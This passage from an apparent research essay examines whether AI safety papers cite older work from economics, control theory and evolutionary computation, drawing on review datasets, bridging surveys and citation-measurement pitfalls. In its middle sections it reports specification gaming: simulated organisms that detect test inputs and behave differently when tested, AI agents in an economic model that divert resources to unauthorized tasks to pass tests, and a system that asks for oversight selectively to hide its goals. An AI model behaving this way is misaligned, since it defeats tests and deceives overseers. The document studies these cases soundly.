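But some of the most serious complaints about prior work were probably classified as novelty problems, among which "Overlapping with prior work" was one of the most frequent. If a reviewer wrote that economists had already proved a paper's main theorem, GPT-4o could reasonably have labeled the comment as a lack of novelty. A count of the "References & Related Work" category would then leave out the kind of case that critics of AI safety have in mind.

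A later classification has a similar category but counts differently. *ACTREVIEW* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorted criticisms of 15,819 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS (2021 to 2023) and the language-processing conference EMNLP (2023) into 17 types. One type combines missing prior work with failure to explain how a paper differs from the work it cites, so it doesn't separate whether AI safety papers cite older research from whether they engage with it.

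Ma and colleagues chart each type of weakness as a share of all weaknesses, not as a rate per review, so the share of related-work complaints could fall simply because reviewers listed more problems with experiments. The data also exclude about a fifth of the papers collected, which lacked usable criticisms or author replies. The two classifications therefore can't be combined into a trend from 2021 to 2025.

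CLAIMCHECK has a "related work" label too, but Ou and colleagues told their annotators to skip comments that only pointed out missing related work. The label marks disputes about a paper's specific claims, so its frequency is weak evidence of how often reviewers notice missing citations. Even for these disputes, expert annotators in a small pilot agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A study of reviews of AI safety papers would need clear rules for what counts as a complaint about prior work, and at least two people to apply them.

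### Four reviews of one AI safety paper

None of these datasets separates AI safety papers from the rest. The public reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper on incomplete objectives, show what comments about missing prior work look like. These reviews came from a search for reviews of papers on misspecified goals, not a random sample, and a single paper can't show how common such comments are.

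The NeurIPS 2020 review form had a heading for the paper's relation to prior work, so all four reviewers had to address it, and each gave a different answer.

| Reviewer | Judgment of how the paper handles prior work | Work requested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knows of no similar earlier work; elsewhere likes the links to research on incomplete contracts | None |
| 2 | "Could have been significantly better" | Discrete choice, quantal response and preference elicitation; links to reinforcement learning and bandit problems |
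| 3 | Covers a wide range but doesn't explain how the paper differs from it | A 2017 paper on learning from human preferences |
| 4 | Cites the relevant work and positions itself well | None |

#### A request for older economics

Reviewer 2 made the only requests that clearly concern an older neighboring field. The reviewer objected that the paper introduces a model of the human without connecting it to existing ones, such as *discrete choice* and *quantal response* models. Economists use discrete choice models to infer how much people value things from what they choose. Quantal response models apply similar mathematics to games between people who sometimes make mistakes. In a common version, a person chooses option $i$ with probability

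$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}}$$

where $U_i$ is the value of the option and $\lambda$ measures how reliably the person chooses. If $\lambda$ is zero, the choice is random. If it is very large, the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and $\lambda = 1$, this is the model from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite only as background.

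This older work might have weakened the paper's guarantee that each small revision of the objective improves the outcome. That guarantee assumes that the human always rewards the attributes that add the most value for the resources they use.

Suppose a platform has two attributes, at 8 and 6, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. Their total is 14, and the lower attribute is the more sensitive one. If the human rewards the lower attribute and the higher one drops to 7.5, the lower one can rise to 6.6, for a total of 14.1. If the human rewards the higher attribute by mistake and it rises to 8.5, the lower one falls to 5.3, and the total drops to about 13.8. The mistake lowers the total by about twice as much as the right choice raises it, so a human who chose wrongly more than a third of the time would lower the total on average.

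Reviewer 2 didn't make this argument, and asked only for a clear connection to existing models and a justification for the new one. Reviewer 3 came closer to the underlying problem without citing any older field. The reviewer pointed out that finding the most sensitive attributes seems to require knowing the human's full utility function, in which case the designer could give the system that function. So a reviewer who doesn't know the older work can still find the weakness it would have exposed, and a count of missed citations wouldn't include that case.

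Reviewer 2 also wanted the paper to cite research by Craig Boutilier and colleagues on preference elicitation, which means learning people's utilities by asking them a series of specific questions. This research is closely related, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose learning about the objective in stages. But Boutilier is a computer scientist, so an analyst who sorted works by their authors' discipline wouldn't count this as a request for work from a neighboring field. The reviewer also gave no title or date, so the analyst couldn't code the age of the missing work.

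#### What the other reviewers didn't ask for

Reviewers 1 and 4 requested no additional references, and Reviewer 1 praised the paper's use of the literature on incomplete contracts. None of the four reviewers mentioned Holmstrom and Milgrom's well-known 1991 article on incentives, even though one asked for specific economic models and another welcomed the links to contracts. The published bibliography also lacks the article, which is at least as close to the paper's subject as the works that Reviewer 2 requested.

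Reviewer 1 recognized an older method in the paper, describing its results on repeated human feedback as roughly gradient descent, a standard way to improve a quantity through many small steps. The reviewer didn't ask for a reference, and textbook methods rarely need one. A study of missed citations would therefore not count every case in which a reviewer notices that an idea is old.

#### How the authors' reply affected the reviews

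Three reviewers added notes after reading the authors' reply. Reviewer 1 raised the score to 7 because the authors planned to simplify the model. Reviewer 4 also raised the score, because the authors proposed to connect the work to a nearer-term problem. Reviewer 3 wrote that the reply hadn't really addressed the comments and left the evaluation unchanged. Reviewer 2, who had asked for the most prior work, did not add a note. None of the three notes mentions a promise to add references.

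The published paper does call preference learning an old problem in economics, citing Bradley and Terry. That sentence may have been added in response to Reviewer 2, or it may already have been in the submission. Only the version the reviewers read would show which. Ou and colleagues excluded accepted NeurIPS papers from their dataset because the conference publishes only the final versions.

The paper's reviews also show how automatic extraction could distort the evidence. Long and colleagues' dataset covers NeurIPS 2020, but Reviewer 2 gave neither a full reference nor a link, so the extraction program would probably have missed all of that reviewer's requests. Reviewer 3 gave a title, a first author and a year for the 2017 machine learning paper, which the program might have recognized. The dataset could therefore have recorded the request for recent work and missed the one for older economics.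 If reviewers tend to name an older field in general terms but a recent paper by its title, the dataset overstates the share of their requests that are for recent work.

### Why a fall in such comments would be ambiguous

Suppose a study found that reviewers of AI safety papers now ask for citations to older research from neighboring fields half as often as they did in 2020. Authors might be citing more of it, or reviewers might know less about those fields and fail to notice what is missing.

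Let $m$ be the share of papers that omit relevant older work, and let $q$ be the chance that a reviewer of such a paper notices and mentions the omission. The share of reviews with a comment about missing older work is then $mq$. We can infer little from this share alone, as the invented numbers below illustrate.

| Situation | Papers that omit relevant older work | Chance that a reviewer mentions it | Reviews with such a comment |
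|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Authors cite more | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Reviewers know less | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Authors cite more, reviewers know more | 40% | 20% | 8% |

In the last row, authors have become better at citing prior work, but reviewers complain more often that it is missing. This could happen if economists and control theorists joined the field, since they would cite their own literature as authors and ask for it as reviewers.

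Conferences have had to recruit many more reviewers, so what reviewers know has probably changed. Kargaran and colleagues collected 7,405 papers from ICLR 2024 and 11,672 from ICLR 2025, and report that the conference reviewed over 19,000 in 2026. Newer reviewers may have had less time to read outside their specialty, but nobody appears to have measured this for AI safety.

Language models could also change the rate. Ma and colleagues note that reviewers and authors increasingly explore using them for help with reviews and for feedback before submission. A reviewer who uses one might request older papers without knowing the older field any better. But if the author had already used one, the paper might cite that work before the reviewer could request it.

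The review form can also affect how often reviewers mention missing prior work. In 2020, NeurIPS asked reviewers to comment on prior work under a separate heading. The written part of ICLR's form in 2024 and 2025 asked for a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, so a reviewer with no strong view of the bibliography could easily leave it out. Fewer comments on prior work at ICLR than at NeurIPS in 2020 therefore wouldn't show that ICLR authors cite better.

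Comparing reviewers of the same paper offers a partial way to separate the two explanations. If two reviewers work independently and are equally likely to notice an omission, both will comment on a share $mq^2$ of papers. Dividing this by the share of reviews with a comment gives

$$\frac{mq^2}{mq} = q$$

So the chance that a second reviewer comments on an omission, given that the first did, estimates how often reviewers notice them. In the table, this chance stays at 10% if authors cite more, but falls to 5% if reviewers know less.

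The method needs a lot of data because such agreement is rare. At the starting point in the table, both reviewers in a pair would comment on only one paper in 200. Four reviewers make six pairs per paper, so if all 2,328 safety papers in the 2026 conference classification had four public reviews, about 70 pairs would agree, with only six or seven of those from before 2024. The method also can't detect a missing older field that none of the reviewers knows.

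## Whether bridging surveys and workshop review changed citing habits

If AI safety researchers now cite more older work than they used to, bridging surveys and specialist workshops might explain why. Bridging surveys save each author the trouble of finding and translating an older field's results. Workshops may bring in reviewers who know the older field and can tell authors what earlier work they have missed. Some AI safety papers do cite bridging surveys, but this doesn't show that the surveys changed anyone's habits, and there is even less evidence that workshops did.

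### How each cause would work

Before citing an older work for a good reason, an author has to find it, see how it applies to their own problem and decide that it matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an author working on reward functions has a 10% chance of coming across the economics of contracts, a 30% chance of then seeing how it applies, and a 50% chance of then deciding that it matters. About 1.5% of such authors would cite it. If a survey raised the first chance to 40% and the second to 80%, 16% would cite it, even though the third stayed at 50%.

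Translating between fields is hard because they can use one word for different things. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* discusses the example of "stability". In some causal research on machine learning, it means that a result holds up when the dataset changes. In control theory, it describes how a system behaves over time, such as whether it settles down after a disturbance. An author who searches for the word will find both literatures and could easily confuse them.

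Workshop review would act later, and on one paper at a time. Suppose 100 submissions omit relevant older work, and 20 of them get a reviewer who knows the older field. If half of those reviewers mention the gap, and 60% of the authors they tell add a reference, six papers change. These numbers are also invented, but they show why the effect could be small even at a well-run workshop.

A bridging survey should affect the citations of authors who read it, wherever they publish, while workshop review should change a paper's citations between submission and publication. If either one changed an author's habits, the change should also appear in that author's next paper.

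### What three surveys brought over

#### The economics and law of contracts

Of the three surveys discussed here, the one by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield fits the definition of a bridging survey best. They wrote it for AI researchers, and 57 of the 80 entries in its bibliography date from before 2015. (One article appears twice.) About 50 of the 57 come from outside AI, mostly from economics and law. Besides comparing the reasons for incomplete contracts with the reasons for faulty rewards, the survey suggests uses for specific results:

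| Older work | Result | Suggested use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grossman and Hart (1986), Hart and Moore (1988) | When a contract can't cover everything, ownership should go to the party whose uncontracted decisions matter most | Reward a system for the wider results of its work as well as for its narrow task |
| Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), Baker and colleagues (1994) | Weaker rewards for measurable tasks can protect tasks that are hard to measure | Reward a self-driving car less for speed, so that it doesn't neglect cooperation with other drivers |
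| Aghion and Tirole (1997) | Having the right to decide is different from having the information to decide well | Model what an AI system believes its human overseer knows |
| Spence (1973) | A costly signal can reveal private information | Treat a system's willingness to ask for human input as a sign of its goals |
| Hart (1988) | The first contract sets the terms for renegotiation | Design the first reward function so that people can change it later |

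In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to gather information. An employer can therefore sometimes get a better-informed agent by staying uninformed, because that makes a promise not to interfere believable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that AI models of human intervention generally predicted it from people's past behavior. The economic model suggests that a system's beliefs about what people know could also matter for human oversight.

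Spence's model explains why employers might pay more for education even if it teaches nothing useful. Education signals ability if less able applicants find it so much harder to get that the higher pay isn't worth it to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see a parallel in a system that can ask a human what to do. A badly aligned system loses more by asking, because the human will replace more of the actions it prefers. But they note that the system could undermine this signal by asking often about decisions on which it already agrees with people and going ahead without asking on the rest.

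Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw their main proposal from legal scholarship. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for moving boxes across a room, and a vase appears in its path. The reward gives the robot no reason to avoid the vase. A human worker with the same written contract would walk around it, because law and custom add terms that nobody wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an aligned system would need to predict which actions a community would penalize and count those penalties against the actions. They present this as a research program and don't test it.

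#### Surprises in evolutionary computation

Lehman and colleagues collected their 32 stories by writing to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution and choosing from 90 submissions. They sorted the stories into four groups: badly specified fitness functions, exploited bugs, solutions that were better than expected, and solutions that resembled those in nature. The first two groups are the most relevant to AI safety.

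In one story, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates eventually rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognize the test inputs and stop reproducing when they encountered them. Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment, but the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up reproduction only some of the time, so some still passed. He solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent. AI safety researchers who rely on tests could learn from both the failed attempts and the solution.

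In another story, from 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that its value overflowed in the simulator and was sometimes recorded as zero, which counted as a gentle landing. Feldt published this work at the time, and it later helped start a field that uses evolutionary search in software engineering.

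Lehman and colleagues wrote their collection of stories for biologists and people who work on digital evolution, though they connect the first group of stories to Goodhart's law. The collection is a bridging survey more because of how it has been used than because it was designed as one. Unlike a survey of contracts, it includes many stories that had not been published before. An author who cites it passes over an older source only when the story had already been published, as Feldt's aircraft had.

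#### Control theory

The most recent of the three, *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), surveys how language models can help engineers design controllers, how concepts from control theory can help steer language models, and how researchers can analyze a language model as a dynamical system. Only the last two subjects bear directly on AI safety, so counting the whole survey as AI safety literature would be generous.

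The survey traces the connection to Norbert Wiener, who in 1948 identified feedback as the basic mechanism of self-regulating systems. It then describes training with human feedback as a control loop in which the language model is the system under control, people's judgments are the signal, and reinforcement learning is the controller.

Nosrati and colleagues describe text generation in similar terms. The model's state changes with each word or word fragment, and the prompt is the control input. A control engineer would ask whether any prompt can move the model to a desired output, and how much effort that would take. The survey also treats *model editing*, which changes a model's parameters to correct a particular answer, as a control problem. The edit should change the answers to related questions without changing the answers to unrelated ones.

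This translation gives readers useful questions but fewer guarantees than control theory usually offers. Nosrati and colleagues acknowledge that most methods for controlling generated text rely on heuristics. The survey appeared in February 2026, so it can't explain any earlier change in references.

### Economists now cite AI safety papers

AI safety research also influences neighboring fields. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents an economic model in which firms give AI agents computing capacity. Each agent divides the capacity between the firm's work and an unauthorized task that earns it a "proxy score", for example by passing a test without solving the intended problem. The paper cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for the gap between a proxy and the true objective, and Amodei and colleagues for the point that a task reward may ignore consequences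 that matter to people.

The model adds a restraint on diversion that the AI safety papers lacked. When agents divert capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. However, diversion also raises the risk of a loss that affects every firm. This weakens the restraint because the loss reduces profits but not the agents' proxy scores.

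Pinter also cites Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, along with a paper they had recommended to AI researchers, Aghion and Tirole (1997). This doesn't show that the bridging survey led anyone to the 1997 paper, since an economist would probably have known it already. Pinter also discusses other economics papers on AI misalignment from 2025 and 2026.

Such papers could complicate a count of references. If an analyst classified Pinter's paper as AI safety research, its many economics references would raise the field's average even if no AI researcher had changed how they cite. Excluding the paper would avoid that problem but hide a real exchange between the two fields.

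### When authors cite the survey and not the originals

A survey can spread an older idea while reducing references to the works it came from. Suppose a share $p$ of papers on a topic cite an original work before the survey appears. Afterwards, a fraction $s$ of those papers' authors cite only the survey, while a fraction $r$ of the other authors follow the survey to an original and cite it. The new share is

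$$p' = p(1-s) + (1-p)r$$

After a survey is published, the number of pre-2015 references could fall even as more papers draw on the older field. In an invented example of 100 papers, ten would cite an original pre-2015 work if there were no survey. With the survey available, six of those ten still cite an original and four cite only the survey. Of the other 90, three cite an original and 27 cite only the survey. The number of papers citing an original therefore falls from ten to nine, while the number citing either an original or the survey rises from ten to 40.

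Substitution is less likely to matter in a field that seldom cites an older literature. A survey can replace few citations there, so even a few readers who follow it to the originals can make up for the loss. In the formula, with $p$ at 10% and $s$ at 40%, references to the originals fall only if $r$ is below about 4.4%.

#### How much reviews redirect citations

The best large study of this effect covers academic journals in general. In *Creative Destruction* (2021), McMahan and McFarland analyzed 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals from 1990 to 2016. The only reviews they counted were articles from Annual Reviews, which invites experts to summarize their fields. They estimated how an article's yearly citations changed after a review cited it, controlling for the article's age, journal, length and other characteristics. Because articles that attract reviews may differ from the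 rest, they also controlled for how often later papers cited an article together with works that a review had covered.

After the first review, an average article received about 11% fewer citations in every later year. This estimate includes articles that no review ever cited, which pull it toward zero. Among the articles that a review cited, the median loss was nearly 40%, though around 30% of them gained citations.

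McMahan and McFarland also report a loss of about 30% for an article's third review, which doesn't fit their model. The model uses the base-2 logarithm of one plus the number of reviews. That value is 1 after the first review and 2 after the third, so the total loss should be

$$1 - e^{-2 \times 0.119} \approx 21\%$$

The main finding doesn't depend on this figure.

They found that before a review, papers on a topic often formed separate clusters, each made up of papers that were cited together. Afterwards, attention shifted to a few papers, especially ones that had linked the clusters. If bridging surveys have the same effect, AI safety authors might all start citing Holmstrom and Milgrom and ignore the rest of the economics of incentives. The number of older references could then rise even as the range of older works cited narrowed.

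These results may not apply to AI safety. The articles in the study mostly lost citations from researchers who might otherwise have read and cited them, whereas many readers of a bridging survey would never have found the originals without it. The 40% figure is therefore a better guide to $s$ than to the survey's overall effect, and it provides no evidence about $r$.

The size of the effect probably also depends on the review and its date. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) examines how often later papers cite a work without citing its predecessors. Its scores for reviews differed between datasets, and were high for those in *Reviews of Modern Physics*, a prestigious journal. Papers may therefore cite famous reviews in place of their sources more often than they do ordinary ones. *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*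 (2025), which covers almost 17 million articles from 2000 to 2024, found that reviews have been losing their citation advantage over other papers. If authors now cite the typical review less, it may take fewer citations from its sources. But narrative reviews, which interpret a literature in prose as bridging surveys do, kept or increased their influence.

#### What later AI safety papers cite

A few papers present older ideas through a bridging survey. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), for example, introduces the principal–agent problem and incomplete contracts by describing what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say about them in their survey. It thus presents an idea from the 1970s through a reference dated 2019, the year the survey appeared in conference proceedings.

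*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) cites the survey alongside much older work, including Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book on choosing between equilibria in games. The survey evidently didn't stop its authors from citing older economics. But the survey doesn't summarize that book, so this example doesn't show whether papers cite the survey instead of the sources it summarizes.

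*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is a better test. It cites both the survey and Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper, one of the originals that the survey explains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper on incomplete objectives also cites the survey, and three of its five older references from neighboring fields appear in the survey's bibliography: Williamson (1975), Klein and colleagues (1978) and Shavell (1980). But Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both this paper and the survey and presumably knew those works already, so the overlap doesn't show that the survey led authors to the originals.

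These papers show that authors can cite a survey and still cite the original papers. They can't show how often that happens. They also can't show what the authors would have cited without the survey, since *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cited older economics two years before the survey appeared.

Textbooks create a similar problem. For control theory, Perrier cites general works such as *Robust and optimal control* and *Nonlinear control systems*. A textbook is often the most helpful reference for a reader from another field. But it may have appeared decades after the result being cited, so an analyst who sorts references by date could underestimate the age of the ideas.

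### What workshop review could have changed

The case for workshops depends first on who reviews the papers. Two natural places to check are the ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS and the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Their calls for papers and instructions to reviewers would need to answer three questions:

- Do the organizers recruit reviewers from economics, control theory, statistics or evolutionary computation?
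- Does the review form ask about prior work, and about older work in particular?
- Do authors have to respond to requests for references before the final version?

It is unverified whether either venue asks for reviewers from other fields or for a check of prior work. The idea that workshop review at these venues improved citations to older fields is therefore only a hypothesis.

A mix of disciplines at a conference wouldn't be enough to support the hypothesis. Roytburg and Miller, who published their co-authorship study in IASEAI's proceedings, describe the conference's community as lying at the intersection of safety, ethics and alignment. Reviewers from that community may notice when a safety paper ignores research on ethics, but they wouldn't necessarily notice a missing result on feedback or contracts.

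Workshops also have weaknesses as a source of lasting change in citing habits. Many machine learning workshops don't publish formal proceedings, so authors can later revise a workshop paper for a conference. A new reference in the later paper could have come from the workshop reviewers, someone in the audience or the conference reviewers. Short workshop papers also leave little room to discuss older work, even when a reviewer asks for it.

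#### Comparing submitted and final versions

Comparing versions of a paper from before and after review would give more direct evidence than counting references in published papers. An analyst would list the references that appear only in the final version, sort them by field and age, check whether a reviewer had asked for them, and read the surrounding text. If a new economics reference comes with a changed assumption or theorem, the author has engaged with the cited work. If it comes with one extra sentence in the related-work section, the reviewer's request may have changed little besides the bibliography.

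Authors would add some references without any prompting from reviewers, because they often find more relevant work while revising and some conferences allow extra pages in the final version. A comparison group would help separate these references from the ones reviewers prompted. Suppose organizers gave a random half of the submissions an additional reviewer from economics. If those papers gained an average of 0.8 older economics references by the final version and the other papers gained 0.3 (these numbers are also invented), the additional reviewer would account for about 0.5 references per paper. Without random assignment, the comparison would be weaker, because organizers would tend to give economists the papers already closest to economics.

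The submitted versions aren't always available, and those of accepted NeurIPS papers aren't public. If authors posted a preprint before review, the first preprint can sometimes be used in place of the submission, but such authors may not be typical.

Even a perfect comparison would miss any economics references that authors added before submission because they expected an economist to review their paper, since these would already be in the first version. It also wouldn't show whether authors who added a reference to satisfy one reviewer ever cited that literature again. To find out whether review changed authors' habits, someone would have to check what the same authors cited in the first versions of their next papers.

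### Why timing alone proves little

The surveys on contracts and digital evolution appeared in early 2018. The field has since grown rapidly, largely through authors from outside the dedicated safety organizations, and specialist workshops and conferences have developed alongside it. Any of these changes could explain a rise in older references after 2018, as could a shift toward topics that have always cited more old research.

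The effect of the survey on contracts is also hard to separate from the effect of economists joining the field. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, co-wrote the survey, and publishing it was part of how she entered the field. If she and other economists then cited economics in their AI safety papers, references to economics would have risen after the survey even if nobody had read it. Growing interest in contracts among AI researchers could also have prompted the survey, rather than resulted from it.

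McMahan and McFarland first compared topics that had received a review with a broad sample of other literature, and the clusters of papers within the reviewed topics appeared to loosen by 0.21 standard deviations. However, reviews tend to cover young topics, which change quickly anyway. When McMahan and McFarland compared the reviewed topics with similar ones that had no Annual Reviews article, the estimate fell by about two-thirds, to 0.07.

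#### A comparison of topics with and without a survey

*Difference-in-differences* is a standard way to make such a comparison. It measures the change in a group that received some treatment and subtracts the change in a group that didn't. Here the groups are research topics, the treatment is a bridging survey, and the outcome is the share of references that are at least ten years old and come from a neighboring field. The numbers in this example are invented.

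| Topic | Before the survey | After the survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a survey | 4.0% | 6.5% | +2.5 points |
| Has no survey | 2.0% | 3.5% | +1.5 points |

The estimated effect is

$$(6.5 - 4.0) - (3.5 - 2.0) = 1.0 \text{ percentage point}$$

A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the survey with 2.5 points. The second topic suggests that 1.5 of those would have happened anyway.

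This reasoning assumes that without the survey, the share would have risen by the same number of points in both topics. Earlier data can test that assumption. If the share in the topic with the survey had already gained 0.7 points more than in the other over an equally long earlier period, and that trend continued, the survey could account for only 0.3 points. The result also depends on whether growth is measured in points or percentages. The share rose by 63% in the topic with the survey and by 75% in the other, so an analyst who compared percentage growth would conclude that the survey had a negative effect.

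The estimate could also reflect a change in who wrote the papers. Suppose that in each topic, half of the later papers come from authors who had published on it before and half from newcomers, and that the returning authors' earlier papers matched the averages for their topics.

| Papers | Topic with a survey | Topic without a survey |
|---|---|---|
| All papers before the survey | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Returning authors, after the survey | 4.6% | 2.5% |
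| Newcomers, after the survey | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| All papers after the survey | 6.5% | 3.5% |

The returning authors' share rose by 0.6 points in one topic and 0.5 in the other, so the survey changed their share by only about 0.1 points. Almost all of the one-point effect comes from newcomers. The survey might have attracted some of them, which would be a benefit, but it wouldn't mean the critics had persuaded established researchers to read more widely.

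If authors cited the survey in place of the originals, this substitution would push the estimate down. The outcome could stay flat or fall even in the topic where knowledge had spread most. An analyst should repeat the calculation with a second outcome, the share of papers that cite either an original or the survey. Researchers in the other topic may also read the survey. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss fairness and shutting systems down as well as reward design, so it would be hard to find a topic in alignment that their survey couldn't have influenced. Any such influence would make the difference between topics smaller than the survey's true effect.

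Finally, the comparison needs many papers. If the outcome varies between papers with a standard deviation of six percentage points, and each topic has $n$ papers in each period, the standard error of the estimate is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 6^2}{n}} = \frac{12}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 50 papers in each of the four groups, the standard error is 1.7 points, larger than the one-point effect in the example. An analyst would need 576 papers in each group to make the effect twice its standard error. The 2026 conference classification found only 114 AI safety papers on all topics from 2019 to 2022. Adding preprints would enlarge the sample, but with a single survey on a single topic, something else that happened to that topic in the same year could still explain a change in citations. A convincing estimate would need several surveys, published at different times and on different topics.

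## What reference counts miss, and a study that would answer the question

A count that sorted the references in AI safety papers by both field and age would still contain errors. Some would understate how much authors use older research, and others would overstate it. An error that stays constant does little harm to a trend. If a database always misses half of the references to older economics, a true rise from 4% to 6% of references appears as a rise from about 2% to about 3%. Errors that change over time are worse because they can create or hide a trend.

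### Missing posts, books and dates

Scholarly databases seldom index forum posts, and they cover preprints unevenly. Critics say researchers neglect older work most in these posts and preprints, so a count that omits them probably makes the field look better than it is. The omission could also create a false trend. If researchers who used to write on LessWrong start submitting to conferences, their citations enter the data for the first time, and the average could fall even though they cite as they always did. Analysts can avoid this by collecting posts as a separate group and taking the cited works from the links in the text, since posts rarely have a formatted bibliography.

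Databases also omit references from the papers they do cover. OpenAlex, an open database, keeps a reference only if the cited document has its own record, while the commercial databases Web of Science and Scopus also keep entries for other documents (Borrego and Urbano, *OpenAlex*, 2025). In one of Borrego and Urbano's examples, OpenAlex lists five of an article's nine references. The four missing items include a 1978 book by the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, even though OpenAlex indexes that book. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) examined papers that all three databases cover and found that OpenAlex lacked about six references per paper that the other two had recorded.

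Much of the classic work in economics and control theory appeared in books, so these losses probably make AI safety papers seem to cite less of it than they do. Suppose a paper has 40 references, and four are to older work from neighboring fields, including two books. If the database loses both books and four recent items, the measured share is 2 out of 34, or 5.9%, instead of 10%.

Coverage can also differ between the neighboring fields. According to *Coverage of highly-cited documents in Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018), Web of Science was missing 11.6% of highly cited documents in engineering and computer science, but only 6.0% in business, economics and management. A count based on Web of Science could therefore understate references to control theory more than references to economics. Scopus was missing less than 3% in both areas.

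The best remedy is to extract references from the papers themselves. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 1.5 million arXiv preprints in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They read the bibliography files submitted with 61% of the papers and used software to extract references from the PDFs of the rest. Across their four collections, a title search in two databases matched 95.1% of the references. After a language model removed non-academic sources and repaired badly extracted titles, 1.54% remained unmatched, and the team looked for those in Google Scholar. A study of AI safety papers should keep the non-academic sources, since they include forum posts. Someone should also read through the unmatched items, which may include old books and technical reports.

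Wrong publication dates make references look older or newer than they are. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) compared 463 papers in OpenAlex with another database and found a different publication year for 162 of them, or 35%. An error of one year matters only for works close to the ten-year cutoff. Reprints are a bigger problem, because a 1975 article listed under the date of its 2018 reprint would count as recent. Analysts should manually check the first publication date of every cited work from a neighboring field.

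### References that overstate use, and ideas with no reference

Authors sometimes cite work that had little or no influence on their research. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes "rhetorical" citing, in which authors cite a work to persuade readers, whether or not it influenced them. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) surveyed authors about their own papers and found that 53.6% of references had at most a minor influence on their research choices. A reference count therefore overstates how much research authors use. The overstatement could grow if critics persuade authors to mention economics but not to use it.

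The same survey gives some reason to trust references to classics. Highly cited works were about twice as likely as others to have had a major influence, and truly famous ones were at least three times as likely. But authors judged the influence of their own references, and *Measuring academic influence* (2015) warns that they may feel obliged to call a respected paper influential.

*How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco, 2026) is the closest model for measuring engagement. It used software to rate how deeply 2,031 papers combining NLP with social science engaged with each work they cited. On a scale from 1 to 5, 64.1% of the ratings were 1 and about 2.3% were 4 or 5. Papers engaged less deeply, on average, with works outside computer science and linguistics.

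In the references that people labeled by hand, authors built on an outside work in 44 of 413 cases (10.7%) and on a work from their own discipline in 43 of 537 (8.0%). But they used a tool or method without real changes in 13% of the outside cases, compared with 21% of the others. Some of the difference in depth may therefore reflect borrowed tools rather than a lack of interest in outside ideas. The sample was deliberately balanced across sections of the papers, so these percentages don't describe all references.

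Authors can also use an idea without citing anything. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term *obliteration by incorporation* for cases where an idea becomes such common knowledge that people stop citing its source. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured this in the full text of physics papers. They used a program to learn which phrases almost always refer to one topic, such as "quantum discord", and which papers authors usually cite for it. They then counted the papers that use the phrase without citing any of those works. Across 343 topics, the original papers gained on average 0.98 of these hidden citations for every ordinary one. The chance that an author who uses the phrase also cites the source fell by about 20% over 20 years.

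Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in computer science. One example is "Kalman", from the Kalman filter in control theory. Earlier researchers had searched by hand for uncited uses of "Nash equilibrium" and "bounded rationality", two ideas from economics. Reference counts will therefore understate how much AI safety papers draw on ideas that have become standard. They could even hide an improvement. Suppose that in 2018, 20 of 100 papers named the principal–agent problem and 15 of those cited a source. If 40 of 100 papers named it in 2026 and 15 of those cited a source, the reference count would show no change, although twice as many papers used the idea.

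Searching the full text for names of older ideas would find these cases. It would also find papers whose authors picked up a phrase such as "Goodhart's law" from other AI safety papers, so someone has to read the passages. The search would miss older ideas that appear under new names.

About 60% of the hidden citations came with a reference to another paper that cites the original. Some of the credit went to reviews and books. Similarly, researchers may cite a survey that bridges fields instead of the works it describes.

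### Old work under the wrong field label

Each cited work needs a field label, and databases often supply only one. An old statistics paper that machine learning researchers now cite constantly may be labeled computer science, which makes AI safety papers seem to draw less on statistics than they do. Books are especially hard to label. Classification programs usually rely on titles and abstracts, and 40% of OpenAlex records have no abstract.

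Analysts often drop papers with too few references labeled by field. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) measured field diversity only in papers that had at least ten labeled references and labels for at least half of their linked references. This is sensible for a study of all science, but in a study of AI safety it could exclude papers that cite many books and posts, and some of those papers may have the strongest connections to older research.

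Mislabeling can also inflate the count, because computer science references are so much more numerous than the rest. Let $p$ be the true share of references to a neighboring field, $s$ the chance that the program recognizes such a reference, and $f$ the chance that it wrongly gives another reference the same label. The measured share is

$$m = sp + f(1-p)$$

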